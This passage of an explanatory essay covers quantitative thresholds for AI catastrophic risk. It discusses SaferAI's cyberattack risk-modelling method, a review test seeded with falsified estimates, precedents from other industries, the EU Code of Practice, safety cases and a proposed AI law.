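Campos and colleagues would allow much less discretion, because their framework treats the tolerated level as a limit that developers must not exceed. When estimates span a 300-fold range, a strict rule could stop a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. But a company with full discretion can ignore any estimate it dislikes. As a compromise, a regulator could require companies to publish any estimate they override and explain why.

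### Modelling the risk of cyberattacks

A SaferAI team led by Malcolm Murray set out to produce better estimates. In December 2025 it published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a six-step method developed mainly on cyberattacks, where AI was already increasing the risk:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The team's categories allowed 560 combinations, so it kept a small set that were plausible and either common in the past or likely to change with AI.
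2. Break each scenario into numbers. These are the attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate those numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying heavily on base rates (how often similar events have happened).
4. Choose tests that indicate how much an AI model could help. The team uses benchmarks that the best models are still far from completing.
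5. Ask experts how models at about five levels of ability would change each number.
6. Combine the estimates into a total for the scenario.

In the fifth step, an expert considers a benchmark task and imagines a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The expert might then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. They do this alone, then discuss their differences and revise their answers. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

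Because consulting experts is slow, the team also tried using a language model in their place. It prompted the model to answer as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and averaged the results. The model's estimates followed trends similar to those of one of the two human groups. This makes the model useful for quick updates, but its estimates may contain the same errors as the experts' estimates.

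With a single set of estimates, the last step is simple arithmetic. If an attacker must complete three steps with chances of 90, 50 and 40 per cent, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18 per cent. If an attacker can try two independent routes with chances of 10 and 20 per cent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28 per cent. When an expert gives a range of plausible values for each number, a computer picks a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. This produces a range of possible losses, from which the team can estimate, for example, the chance that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

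To compare that result with a risk threshold, a regulator needs to know what share of the total risk the scenario accounts for. If the share is a tenth, the scenario should be allowed a tenth of the tolerated risk, much as aviation divides its limit among possible failures. The team can't yet estimate the total risk. It found that experts could make credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, which limited how many it could cover.

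The method has other weaknesses, most of which the team acknowledges:

- It doesn't allow for more people attempting an attack because the attack has become easier.
- Its ranges describe uncertainty about average outcomes, so it probably underestimates the total when a few attacks cause enormous losses.
- It assumes that the tests show a model's full abilities. If they don't, every scenario will understate the risk.
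- The team has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. There may be fewer experts who know both AI and biology.

Its greatest advantage is that events can prove it wrong. One of the team's scenarios predicts a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per criminal group once models reach top scores on a benchmark called BountyBench. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. The increase should be large enough for security firms to notice, so if they see none, the team will know some of its numbers need revision. A forecast that AI will "significantly" help criminals is much harder to refute. For biological weapons, the team has almost no such feedback, although the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk.

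### A check with three false estimates

The team also tested whether its review process would catch bad estimates. It gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with 12 estimated probabilities, three of which it had falsified, along with the reasoning behind them. It warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values but didn't say which ones.

| Step in the attack | Team's real estimate | False estimate | Expert's response |
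|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting confidential files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The expert objected to all three false estimates, each time saying the number should move toward the team's real estimate. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and he knew to look for errors. He called the first two only "a little" high, although the team had raised one of them by 35 percentage points. The published log covers only the false estimates, so readers can't tell how often he objected to real ones.

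Also, the test shows only that the expert and the team held similar beliefs, which they may have formed from the same incidents and reports. It can't show that the real estimates were right, and the team had labelled the evidence behind all three as weak.

### Where precedent returns

The calculation starts from a tolerated level of harm. Koessler and colleagues reviewed how other industries chose theirs and found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere. This may be why many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million per year.

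Copying existing limits gives much less consistent answers for large disasters. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the cited limits on the acceptable yearly chance range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Dutch nuclear rules require an accident that kills 100 times as many people to be 10,000 times less likely.

The 1 in 1,000 in the worked example looks very lenient next to these figures. A government that adopted 1 in a million instead would permit a rise of only 1 in 10 million per attempt, which no practical test could detect. The comparison is rough, because some of the copied limits apply to fixed installations or tunnels, while the example concerns attacks anywhere. But a government that borrows a strict limit from another industry may be unable to tell whether any model meets it.

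A government could instead weigh the harms of AI against its benefits. Few regulators have done this systematically. Maritime regulators are the notable exception, but they also relied on precedent. They calculated how much benefit should justify the risk of one death by looking at aviation, which had good data and an excellent safety record. They measured benefit by company revenue, which for AI would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery that anyone can use.

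The estimates also depend on precedent because the base rates describe past attackers and the experts learned from past attacks. The SaferAI team acknowledges that it favours familiar scenarios over new combinations, such as an AI system that attacks self-driving cars by itself, but considers this acceptable for forecasts of the next 12 months. The same bias would matter more for a threshold meant to prevent an unprecedented disaster.

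Supporters of calculation can reply that it leaves each of these choices open to challenge, as EASA's derivation does. Someone who thinks there are 200 attempts a year can replace the 20 in the example, but a developer that relies on the word "significantly" never has to state a number.

This reply is convincing if the developer publishes the inputs to its calculation. Some of them, such as intelligence on terrorist groups, might have to stay secret, so outsiders could check only part of the calculation. Raman and colleagues also warn that relying only on this kind of analysis may draw attention away from dangers that people can't put probabilities on.

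### What the EU requires companies to justify

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires some parts of such a calculation. Under Measure 1.1, a company's safety framework must describe and justify its criteria for acceptable risk, including its risk tiers, explain how the company uses them, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. The company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, and give the assumptions behind that estimate.

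Before releasing a model, the company has to carry out a full assessment. It identifies the serious risks, develops scenarios for them, tests the model, and models and estimates each risk. Under Measure 4.1, it then determines whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The Code therefore requires most of the steps in a derivation, but it doesn't specify the tolerable level of harm to start from. One company could justify a tier with a calculation like the one above, while another might argue that a model below its tier adds little to the tools of 2021. The AI Office would have to decide whether the second argument is good enough. If it accepted the argument, that company would have relied largely on precedent to meet the requirement that it justify its criteria.

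The Code makes it harder to change the criteria quietly. A company that updates its framework must record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. If a company loosened a tier because its rivals had weaker ones, officials would at least have a written explanation to question.

### Safety cases and Amodei's proposed law

A safety case of the kind OpenAI proposed in September 2026 begins with a claim, such as that a model is safe enough to train further, and supports it with smaller claims and evidence, which can include a quantitative risk estimate. Raman and colleagues favour this approach because it makes developers prove that a model is safe, so regulators don't have to wait for it to fail.

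A tolerable level of harm would have to appear in the main claim of a developer's case, as in "the chance that this training run causes a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000" rather than "this training run is adequately safe." OpenAI's proposal concerns when developers must make their case and what kind of evidence they need, but it does not appear to set the level of risk that the case has to rule out.

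A numerical claim would also be hard to support. The SaferAI paper notes that a developer can be highly confident in the main claim only if it is extremely confident in every claim it depends on. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99 per cent sure of each, it should be only about 90 per cent sure that they are all true. To be 99.9 per cent sure that they are all true, it would need to be about 99.99 per cent sure of each. The 10 per cent chance that at least one claim is false is not the chance of a catastrophe, because a false claim need not lead to one.

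The law that Amodei proposed at the end of November 2026 does not appear to state a tolerable level of harm either. As Mathur describes it, regulators could block a model whose risk they judged unacceptable, and they would also decide what "unacceptable" means.

It would still meet one of the main demands of those who favour calculated thresholds. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the tolerated level, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.

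A regulator can start work without a numerical limit on harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw reactors for 11 years before it adopted its safety goals in 1986. But an AI regulator would have to decide whether to allow its first models within months. Without a stated limit, it would probably judge each model against those it had already allowed. Congress could keep this practice from becoming permanent by giving the regulator a deadline to publish a tolerable level of harm, and by requiring companies to estimate their models' risks and compare them with that level.
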